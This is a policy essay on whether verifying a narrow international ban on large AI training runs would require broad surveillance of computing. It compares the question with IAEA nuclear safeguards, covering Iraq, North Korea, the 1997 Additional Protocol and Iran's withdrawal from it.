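# Whether verifying a narrow AI ban requires broad surveillance of computing

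## What a narrow ban on AI training is and what checking it involves

A narrow ban on AI training is a treaty provision or national law that forbids building AI models above a set size and leaves all other computing lawful. Such bans are so far only proposals. Their supporters hope to stop the most dangerous kind of AI development while letting people keep using existing AI. Much of the doubt about these bans concerns verification, which means checking whether the parties obey. Verifying a rule about one kind of computing may be impossible without monitoring much of the rest.

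A narrow ban could, for example, prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁶ FLOP while still allowing companies to train smaller models, run the models they have, forecast the weather and render films. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that four set a threshold of this kind, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The 10²⁶ figure here is only a round number within that range.

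### The terms of the ban

An AI model is a large set of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers step by step, using a large amount of data, until the model performs well. Inference is running the finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question. A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic step on a computer, such as a multiplication. Total FLOP measures the size of a training run, while FLOP per second measures the speed of the chips. The ban in the example limits total FLOP, so a training run on a small group of chips can also exceed the limit if it lasts long enough.

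A rule's compute threshold is the amount of computation above which the rule applies. It stands in for the abilities of the finished model, which lawmakers care about but which are much harder to measure in advance. The *Summary* of verification methods from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that favors halting the most advanced AI work, calls training compute a useful but imperfect proxy for those abilities. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that training xAI's model Grok 4 took about 5×10²⁶ FLOP, five times the threshold in the example.

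AI chips are processors specialized for this work. They normally sit in data centers, unlike the consumer hardware in laptops and gaming machines. Because they differ in speed, analysts count them in H100-equivalents, a unit named after a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. The peak rate of Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times the H100's, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

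A forbidden run needs only a small share of the world's AI chips. An H100 can do about 2×10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, and in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026), Parshall assumes that training achieves 40 percent of that. At this rate, 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 4,000 H100s for a year, or 48,000 for a month. Chip makers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The year-long run would use one five-thousandth of them.

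### What the other chips are doing

Most of the rest do things the ban permits. The same Epoch AI analysis estimates that the five AI developers with the most computing power together used less than half of the world's working supply at the end of 2025. The remainder probably went to smaller developers, to recommender systems that choose posts and advertisements, and to models for video, biology and robotics.

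Even inside an AI company, the large training runs that produce named models account for a minority of research computing costs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate their share at about 10 percent at OpenAI, 12 percent at Z.ai and 23 percent at MiniMax. (These are shares of money, and shares of FLOP could differ.) The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. A ban that sets a threshold for single runs would allow all of that other work as long as each run stayed below the threshold.

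The same hardware can usually do both lawful and forbidden work. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) describes developers using their fleets of AI chips for research, training and inference, and MIRI notes that most chips that run AI can also train it. Some newer chips, such as Groq's, are for inference only and would probably train models badly if at all, though MIRI thinks a determined state might manage it. For ordinary AI chips, a list of the equipment cannot confirm that a site does only inference. Even a brief switch to training could matter, because the site described in Lee's *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (2025) could finish that many runs in one month.

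### Correctness and completeness

A verifier has to establish that a party's declaration is both correct and complete. The declaration is correct if the reported chips are where the party said they were and are not carrying out a forbidden training run, and complete if it leaves nothing out, such as a large stock of chips held elsewhere. Nuclear inspectors also check for both, and the Additional Protocol of 1997 widened their access largely to help them verify completeness.

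Verifying that an operator's declarations are correct does not help find computing that was never declared. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a strong test of correctness. The verifier records a timestamped digital fingerprint of all the data that enters or leaves a data center, and the operator must later show that its declared jobs account for that traffic. If the method works, no undeclared job can run on those machines. It does not check machines in another building, and the proposal expressly excludes undeclared computing resources from its scope. An operator who wants to cheat and expects good inspections at the declared site therefore has a strong incentive to use an undeclared one.

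The available tools are much the same for either task. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) sort ten of them into three groups. A state can use the first group, national technical means, without the other side's permission: satellite images, estimates of energy use, customs records, financial intelligence and reports from insiders. Inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI developers need permission. Hardware methods, such as chips that report their location or signal a forbidden use, need rules that bind the chip makers. Together, these methods should give reliable warning before a violator has gained a real advantage.

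An inspector tests correctness by visiting places that have AI chips. Checking completeness extends beyond the AI industry, because showing that there are no other AI chips requires looking in places that probably have none.

Parshall has estimated what this could involve in the United States. Suppose a violator splits a run of 10²⁶ FLOP among groups of 16 H100s, the largest group that could go unregistered under a draft treaty from MIRI. Each group draws about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 households, and its power use is hidden by sharing the electricity meter of a business that uses at least five times that much. About 131 groups could finish the run in two years, and about 235,000 American sites use enough power to hide one. Inspectors choosing among those sites at random would need fewer than 3,000 visits a year to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one group within the two years,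 assuming a visit always detects a group that is there. OSHA, the federal workplace-safety agency, makes about 30,000 inspections a year.

That is a modest budget, but the inspections would be a bigger imposition on businesses. On Parshall's figures, inspectors would make about 5,300 visits over the two years and could expect to find hidden chips on around three of them. If nobody were cheating, all the visits would be to businesses that had done nothing wrong, but inspectors would still have to make them to establish that there were no hidden chips.

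### The argument that narrow bans need broad checking

Put as a chain, the case runs like this:

1. A forbidden training run looks much like lawful computing.
2. A single successful act of cheating could do great harm.
3. A verifier must therefore account for all the equipment that could carry out a forbidden run.
4. Most of that equipment does lawful work, so the checking reaches far beyond the ban.

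Koopmanschap and Barten base their whole scheme on the third step, that a control regime must cover every place with enough capacity to break the agreement. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) reach the same step because they expect distrust between countries. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the MIRI draft, they argue that voluntary declarations would not be enough, because China and the United States would each assume that the other was hiding chips.

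How closely a forbidden run resembles lawful work is an empirical question that depends on what the verifier can measure. The two may use identical chips in different ways. Large training runs need very fast links between chips, and MIRI's *Summary* suggests that power draw and network traffic could help outsiders tell one kind of job from another. It also warns that these indirect signs are hard to rely on when an operator is trying to disguise them. If the signs proved reliable, checks at declared sites could be quite narrow. They would help less in confirming that every site has been declared, since somebody has to find a site before measuring its traffic.

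The claim about harm combines a forecast with a judgment about acceptable risk. Scher and colleagues believe that superintelligence, AI far better than humans at all mental tasks, could cause human extinction, and on that view even one successful violation is unacceptable. But the harm would come from a dangerous model, and a training run can exceed the ban's threshold without producing one. Scher and colleagues say nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, so they set their threshold low, below the scale of some models already in public use. A run slightly over it might do no damage. A verifier who was sure of catching much larger runs might then accept missing the smaller one, and would have fewer places to search.

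"All the equipment" can leave out a few stray chips, as long as together they could never complete a forbidden run. Scher and colleagues similarly argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate from public data that roughly a million of the world's 20 million AI chips have no traceable owner. If those chips are about as fast as H100s, that is some 250 times as many as the year-long run in the example requires. Governments know more than the public record shows, but how much more is an empirical question.

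The last of the four steps is the least precise. Accounting for a chip could mean recording its serial number and address or reading every job it runs, and the premises are consistent with either.

### Four questions about breadth

"Broad" can therefore refer to how much equipment a scheme covers, how much inspectors learn about lawful work, which people they watch, or what else anyone could do with the data. A scheme may be broad in one of these ways and narrow in another.

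Monitoring can be limited to AI chips. In 2023 an essay in the magazine Asterisk proposed a registry of who holds each advanced chip, and compared it with the existing registers for cars, company shares and nuclear material. Ordinary processors and gaming cards could be left out, since MIRI considers most of them too weak for now to need monitoring. That may change, because Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If it continued, a model that takes 4,000 H100s one year to train today would take about 50 in four years. Eventually consumer computers would be enough, and Scher and colleagues consider monitoring those morally undesirable, whether or not it is feasible. They give this as a reason to restrict research into better training methods as well, which would mean the ban was no longer narrow.

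How much inspectors learn about the computing work is separate from how many machines they cover. Wasil and colleagues describe limited access that would let inspectors rule out a forbidden run but not see which tasks a data center performs. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), think states could verify rules on data-center AI within a few years if they made a serious effort. Their scheme uses special-purpose hardware in the data centers and a jointly verified facility that can process sensitive data without exposing it. Inspectors using such a system could cover every AI chip in the world and still learn little about the work the chips do.

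A registry would mostly list large companies. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A search for hidden sites would affect others, including business electricity customers, buyers of hardware and their banks. The MIRI draft also proposes interviews with AI researchers, and estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of them have the relevant skills. The interviews are included mainly because the draft restricts research as well as training, so much of the reason for them would not apply to a ban on training runs alone.

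Data collected to check compliance can also be used for other purposes. In 2020, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman argued that arms control is rare because monitoring must reveal enough to prove compliance, but not so much that it endangers the state being monitored. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that new technology can make agreements harder to reach when it improves espionage as well as monitoring. Data that a government gathers at home can also be passed to other agencies. Sacramento's municipal utility gave police who were looking for cannabis growers lists of customers whose average load exceeded 3.8 kilowatts. Parshall cites this case as a precedent for finding hidden chips.

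## Nuclear inspections before 1991 and Iraq's undeclared programme

Since the 1970s, nuclear inspectors have worked on a problem much like the one an AI training ban would create. Uranium can fuel a power station or, if a country enriches it enough, a bomb. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, forbids most countries to build nuclear weapons, lets them use nuclear energy, and requires them to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). For about twenty years, the inspectors mostly checked what countries had declared. In 1991 they discovered that Iraq had been hiding a large weapons programme.

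### How the 1972 agreement works

The inspection rules come from a model agreement that IAEA member states negotiated in 1970 and 1971. The IAEA published it as *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (1972), also known as INFCIRC/153. A country that signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement based on this model accepts checks on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. The checks are only meant to verify that none of it goes into weapons.

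The country first declares its nuclear material, within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. It also describes the design of each facility. The two sides use the design to divide the site into accounting zones and agree on strategic points, where measurements, seals or cameras can track material as it moves. The operator then keeps accounts much as a warehouse does, and the country reports changes monthly.

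Inspectors audit those accounts, a method called material accountancy. Suppose a fuel plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of uranium, receives 50 and ships 40. According to the books, 110 kilograms should remain. If a physical count finds 109.5, half a kilogram is "material unaccounted for", and the IAEA has to judge whether measurement error explains the gap. Inspectors can take their own measurements and samples, but on a routine visit they may go only to the strategic points and see only the required records. The agreement also limits inspection time for a reactor to one-sixth of an inspector's working year, or 50 days.

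The technical goal is to detect the diversion of a "significant quantity" in time to respond. A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which a country might make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. For low-enriched uranium, it is 75 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that bomb makers need. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* calculates that 375 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20 percent contains this amount. How quickly inspectors need to detect a loss depends on how much work it would still take to turn the material into a bomb. The IAEA's usual goals are one month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium still inside spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium.

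According to the same analysis, the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium are about eight times too high. If so, inspectors could meet their goal and still miss several bombs' worth of material. A compute threshold could likewise miss dangerous models if they take less compute to train than its drafters assumed.

### Why states kept inspectors to agreed points

Governments wanted inspections that would not expose their nuclear industries. INFCIRC/153 requires the IAEA to avoid hampering economic development, request only the minimum information it needs and protect commercial secrets. The IAEA may not share what it learns with anyone, including other governments, with narrow exceptions for its own board and staff. A country can also object to a particular inspector.

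Much of the pressure to limit inspections came from members of Euratom, the European Community's nuclear organization. According to David Fischer's official history of the IAEA, quoted in the Arms Control Law blog post *A Response to Laura Rockwood* (2014), their delegations secured two limits on routine inspections. Inspectors would verify only nuclear material, and only at points agreed in advance. In return, the delegations accepted that "special inspections" could go further if the IAEA's Board of Governors, its 35-country executive body, considered them necessary.

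There was also a technical argument for this. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, a history from Brookhaven National Laboratory (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010), says the negotiators thought obtaining nuclear material was the hardest part of building a bomb, so a system that accounted for the material could ignore most of the surrounding industry. Leaving out mines, ore processing and small research quantities also kept the cost down. The system worked within its limits, and Rosenthal and colleagues report no significant diversions of declared material. But accounting can reveal theft only from stocks that have been recorded.

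### What inspectors found in Iraq

Iraq belonged to the NPT and had a comprehensive safeguards agreement. It had declared two research reactors and a laboratory that made fuel, all at the Tuwaitha research center near Baghdad. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council gave the IAEA much wider powers in Iraq than any safeguards agreement did, and inspectors began to find the facilities Iraq had not declared.

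Iraq had been pursuing several routes to a bomb at once. Most involved enriching uranium, or raising its share of uranium-235. One method used powerful magnets to separate lighter atoms from heavier ones, which the United States had done in the 1940s and largely abandoned. Another used gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed. Iraqi scientists had also experimented with chemical enrichment and, until 1987, worked on gaseous diffusion. They had also extracted small amounts of plutonium from uranium they had secretly irradiated.

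Iraq's enrichment work had not produced weapons-usable uranium by the time of the war, according to *The IAEA Additional Protocol* (Hirsch, 2004). But Iraq also planned a "crash program" that would have taken highly enriched fuel from a reactor under IAEA inspection. Before the war, analysts thought Iraq was at least four or five years from having enough material for a bomb. David Kay, who had led inspections there, later told the US Senate that it had been 12 to 18 months away.

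Iraq did some of its secret work at Tuwaitha, a site that IAEA inspectors were already visiting. There it separated plutonium, converted uranium and tested its magnetic enrichment equipment in buildings it had never declared. Rosenthal and colleagues reproduce a map that shows these buildings among the ones the IAEA was visiting. Inspectors had no routine right to enter the undeclared buildings. The larger plants were elsewhere in the country, including two for magnetic enrichment and one meant to produce centrifuges.

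Inspectors can be misled by an accurate account, as Iraq's uranium supply shows. Iraq declared the ore concentrate it bought from Niger and Portugal, and did not misuse it. But it supplied its secret conversion plant with more than 100 tons of concentrate that it had produced itself. INFCIRC/153 did not require Iraq to report that production, because full accounting starts only when uranium is pure enough for making fuel or for enrichment. An inspector who checked every kilogram of the imported concentrate would have found nothing wrong.

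### North Korea's first declaration

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992. Its initial declaration listed a reactor at Yongbyon and a "radiochemical laboratory" that was really a large plant for extracting plutonium from used fuel. North Korea told the IAEA that it had run the plant only once, on a few dozen damaged fuel rods, and had obtained less than 100 grams of plutonium.

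Inspectors tested this by analyzing plutonium samples and wiping surfaces inside the plant for traces of material. The results pointed to several runs. The United States then supplied satellite images of two undeclared structures nearby, which appeared to be disguised stores for radioactive waste. Samples of the waste could have helped show how much plutonium North Korea had made. When the IAEA asked to visit, North Korea refused, saying the sites were military and unrelated to the plant.

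Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, formally requested a special inspection. North Korea refused, even after the agency's board demanded the inspection in February 1993, and threatened to leave the NPT. The board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which could not compel it to comply either. Negotiations with the United States then produced a freeze on the Yongbyon facilities.

In North Korea, inspectors caught a false declaration under an ordinary INFCIRC/153 agreement, though people often pair the case with Iraq as a failure of safeguards. Rosenthal and colleagues think it probably helped that the suspect sites were at or near declared ones, so the case is little evidence of whether inspectors could find a plant far from any declared site. The IAEA also had no way to make the North Korean government grant access.

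### Why the inspectors had missed Iraq's program

Part of the explanation is that the rules required Iraq to report too little, which stricter audits at Tuwaitha would not have fixed. Three large plants were still under construction when the war began, and Iraq had no firm obligation to report them until 180 days before it brought in nuclear material. It also did not have to report workshops that made centrifuge parts, as long as they handled no uranium. Countries that sold it specialized equipment did not have to tell the IAEA.

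The IAEA did have powers it was not using. INFCIRC/153 allows a special inspection whenever the information a country provides is "not adequate" for the IAEA to fulfill its responsibilities. Access normally needs the country's agreement, but the IAEA's board can demand action that it considers essential and urgent. Officials came to see special inspections as a confrontational step that needed strong justification, and before the North Korean case the IAEA had carried out only one, in Romania, at the government's own request. The IAEA also rarely rechecked the design of facilities once they were running, though it had the right to, and it did not systematically review published information. *INFCIRC 153 After 25 Years* (1997) recalls that Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 had already raised doubts about whether inspectors would detect misuse of the reactor in time.

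Even a bolder IAEA would have needed to know where to look. At least one government suspected the enrichment plant at Tarmiya before the war, but it expected to find centrifuges there, and the plant enriched uranium with magnets. Other governments were intercepting Iraq's secret purchases of centrifuge equipment but did not give the IAEA evidence it could act on, perhaps because they did not know where in Iraq the equipment was going. Rosenthal and colleagues doubt that a tip about Tarmiya alone would have justified a special inspection. After the war, foreign intelligence led inspectors to hidden equipment and to a store of documents about the weapons program. Blix told the board in December 1991 that no inspectorate could search a whole country blindly.

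All three explanations are partly right, but for different places. Inspectors were already at Tuwaitha, so the obstacle there was mostly limited access within the site. For the distant plants, the obstacle was a lack of information, made worse by gaps in what Iraq had to report. Unused authority probably mattered less than it seems to in hindsight. The IAEA could have asked for a special inspection at Tarmiya, but it had no strong reason to choose it over thousands of other industrial sites.

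South Africa had the same kind of agreement as Iraq, based on INFCIRC/153, but it chose to cooperate, which allowed inspectors to make a fairly thorough search. It joined the NPT in 1991 and let them visit any location they thought necessary. They investigated a nuclear test shaft in the Kalahari Desert, hidden under a concrete pad where mechanics were servicing vehicles. Their questions contributed to the government's decision in 1993 to disclose that it had once built nuclear weapons.

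In all of these cases, inspectors needed to enter particular buildings and know about certain workshops and imports, but they did not need to watch everybody. But many of their leads came from satellites and intelligence services, whose monitoring was much broader than anything in the agreement. A treaty on AI training could likewise keep its own inspections narrow by relying on national intelligence services, though some of the surveillance would then happen outside the treaty.

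### Did the agreement already cover completeness?

The Additional Protocol of 1997 later widened reporting and access, but lawyers still disagree about whether the IAEA already had the authority to look for undeclared material. Laura Rockwood, a senior IAEA lawyer until 2013, argues in *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* that it did. She starts with the second paragraph of INFCIRC/153, which gives the IAEA the "right and obligation" to ensure that safeguards apply to all nuclear material in peaceful use. During the negotiations, one country proposed limiting inspections to the material that a state had reported, and the others rejected the proposal.

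Rockwood also cites decisions the board made before the protocol was drafted. In September 1991 it asked for a check that South Africa's inventory was both correct and complete, and in 1993 it did much the same for North Korea. In her view, the earlier focus on declared sites was a habit with no basis in law, and the protocol gave inspectors better tools for a duty they already had.

The law professor Dan Joyner, who wrote the Arms Control Law reply, reads the same paragraph differently. It provides for safeguards "in accordance with the terms of this Agreement", and apart from special inspections, those terms contain procedures only for declared material. In his view, the IAEA has no authority beyond those procedures. He also argues that the board's decisions do not settle the matter, because each agreement is a treaty between the IAEA and a country, and one party cannot interpret it alone.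 Rockwood's reading would let inspectors go anywhere, as often as they liked, which is more than the Additional Protocol allows. Joyner finds it absurd to suppose that any state had agreed to that.

Both sides accept that a special inspection could reach an undeclared site. They disagree about whether the IAEA may look for signs of undeclared work on its own initiative, and whether it may decline to clear a country until that country has answered its suspicions. This mattered in 2014 because Iran had no Additional Protocol in force. Rockwood warned that, on the critics' reading, a country without one could stop the IAEA from following up evidence of hidden work.

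The record of the protocol's negotiation offers some support to each side. Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010), in the second volume of the Brookhaven history, found that governments and IAEA staff either wanted explicit new authority or assumed they needed it, so they avoided a long legal argument. They conclude that the protocol's existence suggests the IAEA could not impose the measures it contains without one. In Arms Control Law's *Additional Protocol Negotiating History* (2014), Joyner claims this as clear support for his position.

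It supports him on the specific powers that the protocol added. It is weaker evidence about the underlying duty, because the first volume of the same history says that INFCIRC/153's basic undertakings covered completeness but that its detailed procedures hindered this, which is close to Rockwood's position. An AI treaty that banned all large training runs but gave inspectors procedures only for declared data centers would invite the same dispute.

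## The Additional Protocol of 1997: wider reporting and access, and their limits

A country can largely avoid that legal dispute by accepting an additional protocol to its existing safeguards agreement. The IAEA's board approved the standard text, the Model Additional Protocol, in May 1997. It requires governments to report a good deal of lawful work that involves no nuclear material, and it lets inspectors go beyond the agreed strategic points. The governments that negotiated it also limited both the reporting and the access.

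### Programme 93+2

The protocol came out of a review that IAEA staff launched in December 1993. They called it Programme 93+2 because they hoped to finish it in about two years. The review took more than three, and the American delegate said at a meeting at the end that the name was becoming an embarrassment. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1997) contains the minutes of that meeting and a history of the review.

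In June 1995, the staff divided their proposals into two parts. Part 1 contained measures they thought existing agreements already allowed. The IAEA's *Additional Protocol* gives the examples of satellite images, environmental sampling and earlier information about the design of new plants. The staff also drew on published information and tested unannounced inspections and sensors that send readings to the IAEA by telephone or satellite. Part 2 contained measures that needed new legal authority, mainly reports on and access to the whole nuclear fuel cycle, from uranium mines to nuclear waste.

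In environmental sampling, inspectors wipe surfaces for traces of nuclear material, as they had in North Korea. A laboratory can tell from the particles whether a plant has enriched uranium further than its owner declared. By mid-1997, inspectors had taken baseline samples at eight enrichment plants in five countries. They had also sampled 39 hot cells, which are shielded rooms for handling highly radioactive material, in 26 countries.

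Most of the Part 1 measures gathered more information from places inspectors could already visit, or from sources that required no visit. The Part 2 measures extended to companies and laboratories that had never dealt with the IAEA. A committee of 61 countries negotiated the Part 2 measures between July 1996 and April 1997.

### What governments have to report

The resulting text is the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (INFCIRC/540, 1997). Article 2 lists the reports governments must make. They send most of these within 180 days after the protocol takes effect and update them every May. Reports on equipment exports are due every quarter.

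| What the government reports | Is nuclear material present? | When inspectors may visit |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel-cycle research that the government funds, authorizes or controls | No | To resolve a question about the reports |
| Private research on enrichment, reprocessing or certain waste | No | To resolve a question |
| Every building on a nuclear site | Not necessarily | Selectively, without a prior question |
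| Makers of 15 kinds of equipment and material | Not normally | To resolve a question |
| Uranium mines and ore-processing plants | Yes, though ore itself does not legally count | Selectively |
| Large stocks of impure uranium or thorium, exempted material and some waste | Yes | Selectively |
| Exports of listed equipment | No | To resolve a question, in the importing country |
| Fuel-cycle plans for the next ten years | No | No visit attached |

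Five of the eight rows cover lawful activity that normally involves no nuclear material, and a sixth, buildings on a site, often covers such activity too. A government must report a company that makes rotor tubes for centrifuges even if the company has never handled uranium. It must also report makers of reactor control rods or very pure graphite, both of which have ordinary uses in power stations. Hirsch gives the example of the Kalaye Electrical Company, a workshop that Iran admitted in 2003 was producing centrifuge parts. Under the protocol, Iran would have had to report it.

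The reports on such places are fairly general. For an equipment maker, the government describes the scale of operations. Hirsch explains that the drafters kept this requirement vague to protect commercial secrets. The definition of research excludes theoretical and basic science, as well as work on medical or agricultural uses. The government only has to make "every reasonable effort" to find out about private research. American companies and laboratories report on standard forms, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Additional Protocol Handbook for Sites* includes one for research with neither nuclear material nor government involvement.

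Governments have to report on nuclear sites in more detail. The government supplies a map and describes each building's use, along with its contents if the use does not make them obvious. The government decides where the site's boundary lies, but has to include service buildings such as waste stores. The IAEA can also ask about places outside the boundary that it thinks may be connected with the site.

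Export reports let the IAEA compare one country's account with another's. If a government reports selling centrifuge parts to a country whose government has not mentioned a centrifuge program, inspectors have a specific question to ask. They had no such question about Iraq. The same method could work for AI chips if both sellers and buyers had to report them.

### Where inspectors may go

The protocol calls its visits complementary access. Hirsch says the drafters chose the term to sound less confrontational than "special inspection".

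Inspectors have the strongest rights at or near places with nuclear material. They can choose any building on a nuclear site, or any reported mine, without needing grounds for suspicion. They normally give at least 24 hours' notice. If they are already inspecting the site, two hours is enough, and in exceptional cases less. At Tuwaitha, the two-hour rule would have let them visit the undeclared buildings on the same day.

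Inspectors may visit a laboratory or factory without nuclear material only to resolve an inconsistency in the government's reports or a question about whether they are correct and complete. The government gets a chance to explain first, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. Inspectors can look around, take samples, measure radiation and read the relevant production and shipping records. A government that is "unable" to provide access has to satisfy the IAEA some other way. Hirsch says "unable" was meant as a high standard, met only if the visit conflicted with a fundamental law of the country.

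The protocol also covers unreported locations. To resolve the same kinds of question, the IAEA may ask to take environmental samples, such as soil, anywhere in the country. Inspectors may look around and use radiation detectors only if the sampling results leave the question open. If the government cannot let them in, it must try to arrange sampling at an adjacent location or find another solution.

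Hirsch thinks this power would have let the IAEA visit many suspicious locations in Iraq before 1991. Inspectors would still have needed a reason to pick Tarmiya, and the wider reports, satellite images and export data were supposed to give them one.

### Limits on the inspectors

Article 4 bars the IAEA from "mechanistically or systematically" verifying the new reports. Inspectors systematically check a country's uranium accounts under the older rules, but they may not check equipment makers the same way, for example by visiting every listed factory each year. Brazil's delegate particularly welcomed this article and its provisions on non-nuclear installations.

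For each visit, the IAEA gives the government written notice of its reasons and of what inspectors plan to do. Visits take place during working hours unless the government agrees otherwise, and its officials may accompany the inspectors as long as they do not delay them. A government can reject a proposed inspector within three months and, as Hirsch notes, need not say why.

Governments can also ask for managed access, which means arranging a visit to protect commercial information, physical security, and knowledge that would help others build bombs. For example, a company might cover equipment or switch off its computer screens before inspectors arrive. These arrangements must not stop inspectors from obtaining credible assurance that there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity at the location. Governments and inspectors can easily disagree about how much can be hidden under that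 rule. The protocol has no dispute procedure of its own, so they would have to use the one in the safeguards agreement.

Confidentiality worried many delegations. Article 15 requires strict protection of industrial secrets, under rules that the board approves and periodically reviews. South Korea's delegate called confidentiality the most sensitive issue in Part 2, because the IAEA would hold much more commercial information than before. The agency had already adopted procedures that kept laboratories from knowing where each environmental sample came from.

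Governments were most cautious about wide-area sampling, in which inspectors collect air, water or soil at many locations across a region to look for signs of nuclear work. This comes closest to general surveillance, because it starts without a suspect. The IAEA cannot request it until the board has approved the method and its procedures, and must also consult the country concerned. In 2004, Hirsch described the technology as not fully developed and expected many countries to resist it because it is indiscriminate. An AI treaty could likewise require a separate political decision before inspectors search a whole country's electricity records.

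Blix told the board that the new system would not detect everything. He thought complete detection would be prohibitively expensive and probably unattainable.

### Who has accepted the protocol

Adopting the protocol is voluntary, but a country with a comprehensive safeguards agreement must accept the whole text if it adopts it. At the end of 2024, 137 of the world's 188 countries without nuclear weapons had both the agreement and the protocol in force, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Another 47 had only the safeguards agreement, and four had neither.

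The holdouts with substantial nuclear programs at that date included Argentina, Brazil, Egypt and Iran. Argentina and Brazil had supported the text in 1997. Egypt did not block it, but its delegate feared that stronger inspections would widen the gap between countries that had given up nuclear weapons and countries that had not. Algeria signed in 2018, but the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* shows no date of entry into force.

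Countries with nuclear weapons set their own terms. China offered reports mainly about its dealings with countries that had no nuclear weapons. France's delegate pointed out that a recognized nuclear power could not, by definition, be suspected of a secret weapons program. India and Pakistan, which were outside the NPT, argued that the protocol was irrelevant to them because they had never promised to declare everything.

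Belgium, Canada, Germany, Japan and Spain opposed American efforts to strengthen the draft protocol because it would not apply to the United States. Their objection was partly commercial, since their companies would have to file reports and admit inspectors while American competitors would not. President Clinton overcame the objection by promising to apply the measures in the United States too.

The American version contains every provision of the model, plus a national security exclusion. This lets the government keep inspectors away from activities of "direct national security significance", and from associated places and information. In a 2002 letter to the IAEA, Ambassador Kenneth Brill wrote that the United States alone would decide when to use the exclusion, without review, and intended to make "full and repeated use" of it. Linton Brooks, who ran the American nuclear weapons complex,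 assured the Senate that the exclusion was "not a national inconvenience exception".

Hirsch counts only 18 IAEA inspections in the United States from 1980 to 2004, though more than 250 facilities were eligible. The American commitment was therefore mostly a way to persuade other countries. The United States' right to exclude sites from inspection does not undermine the NPT's ban on new nuclear powers, because the treaty allows the United States to have nuclear weapons. A training ban that applied to the United States could not allow the same exclusion, because the government could carry out a forbidden training run in any data center it excluded.

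### Iran's withdrawal from the protocol

Iran signed an additional protocol in 2003 but never ratified it. It applied the protocol voluntarily until 2006, and again from 2016 under its nuclear deal with six world powers. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2021. The IAEA then lost complementary access and the right to reports on workshops that make centrifuges. Iran's ordinary safeguards agreement remained in force.

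Inspections under that agreement have since largely broken down too. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and a second war began in February 2026. Inspectors returned to many undamaged facilities in 2025 (IAEA, 2025), but Iran has not let them into the bombed ones. In January 2026, the agency warned Iran that without reports and access it could not conclude that declared material was still in peaceful use (IAEA, 2026).

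A new deal has not resolved this. In June 2026, IAEA chief Rafael Grossi said the deal gave inspectors access, while Iran's deputy foreign minister said there were no plans to let them in (Reuters, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*, 2026). The IAEA has since reported Iran to the Security Council (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026).

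Stephanie Liechtenstein of the Associated Press reported in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) that, as of November, Iran refused to discuss a return to inspections while the American president was threatening further attacks. The IAEA had not been able to verify Iran's stock of near-weapons-grade uranium since June 2025. It was also increasingly concerned about an enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran had told it about shortly before the 2025 attack. Inspectors had to cancel their first visit to the plant because the bombing began that day.

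Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, argues that blaming Iran for the disruption confuses the victim with the aggressor, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV. The attacks may explain why the bombed sites are closed, but Iran had given up the protocol four years earlier. A government can easily drop a voluntary agreement when relations deteriorate, which is when other governments most want the information.

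Liechtenstein also reports that the United States has offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear program. Iran responded by reminding the IAEA to keep its findings confidential. A government that expects air strikes has reason to worry about who sees the inspectors' maps, and it could have the same fear about lists of its data centers.

### Fewer routine inspections in return

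Several governments expected something in return for the extra reporting. Canada's delegate argued in 1997 that inspectors should check power reactors less intensively in any country that could give credible assurance that it had no hidden nuclear work. Germany and South Korea also wanted routine checks reduced, and Australia expected a lighter burden on the nuclear industry.

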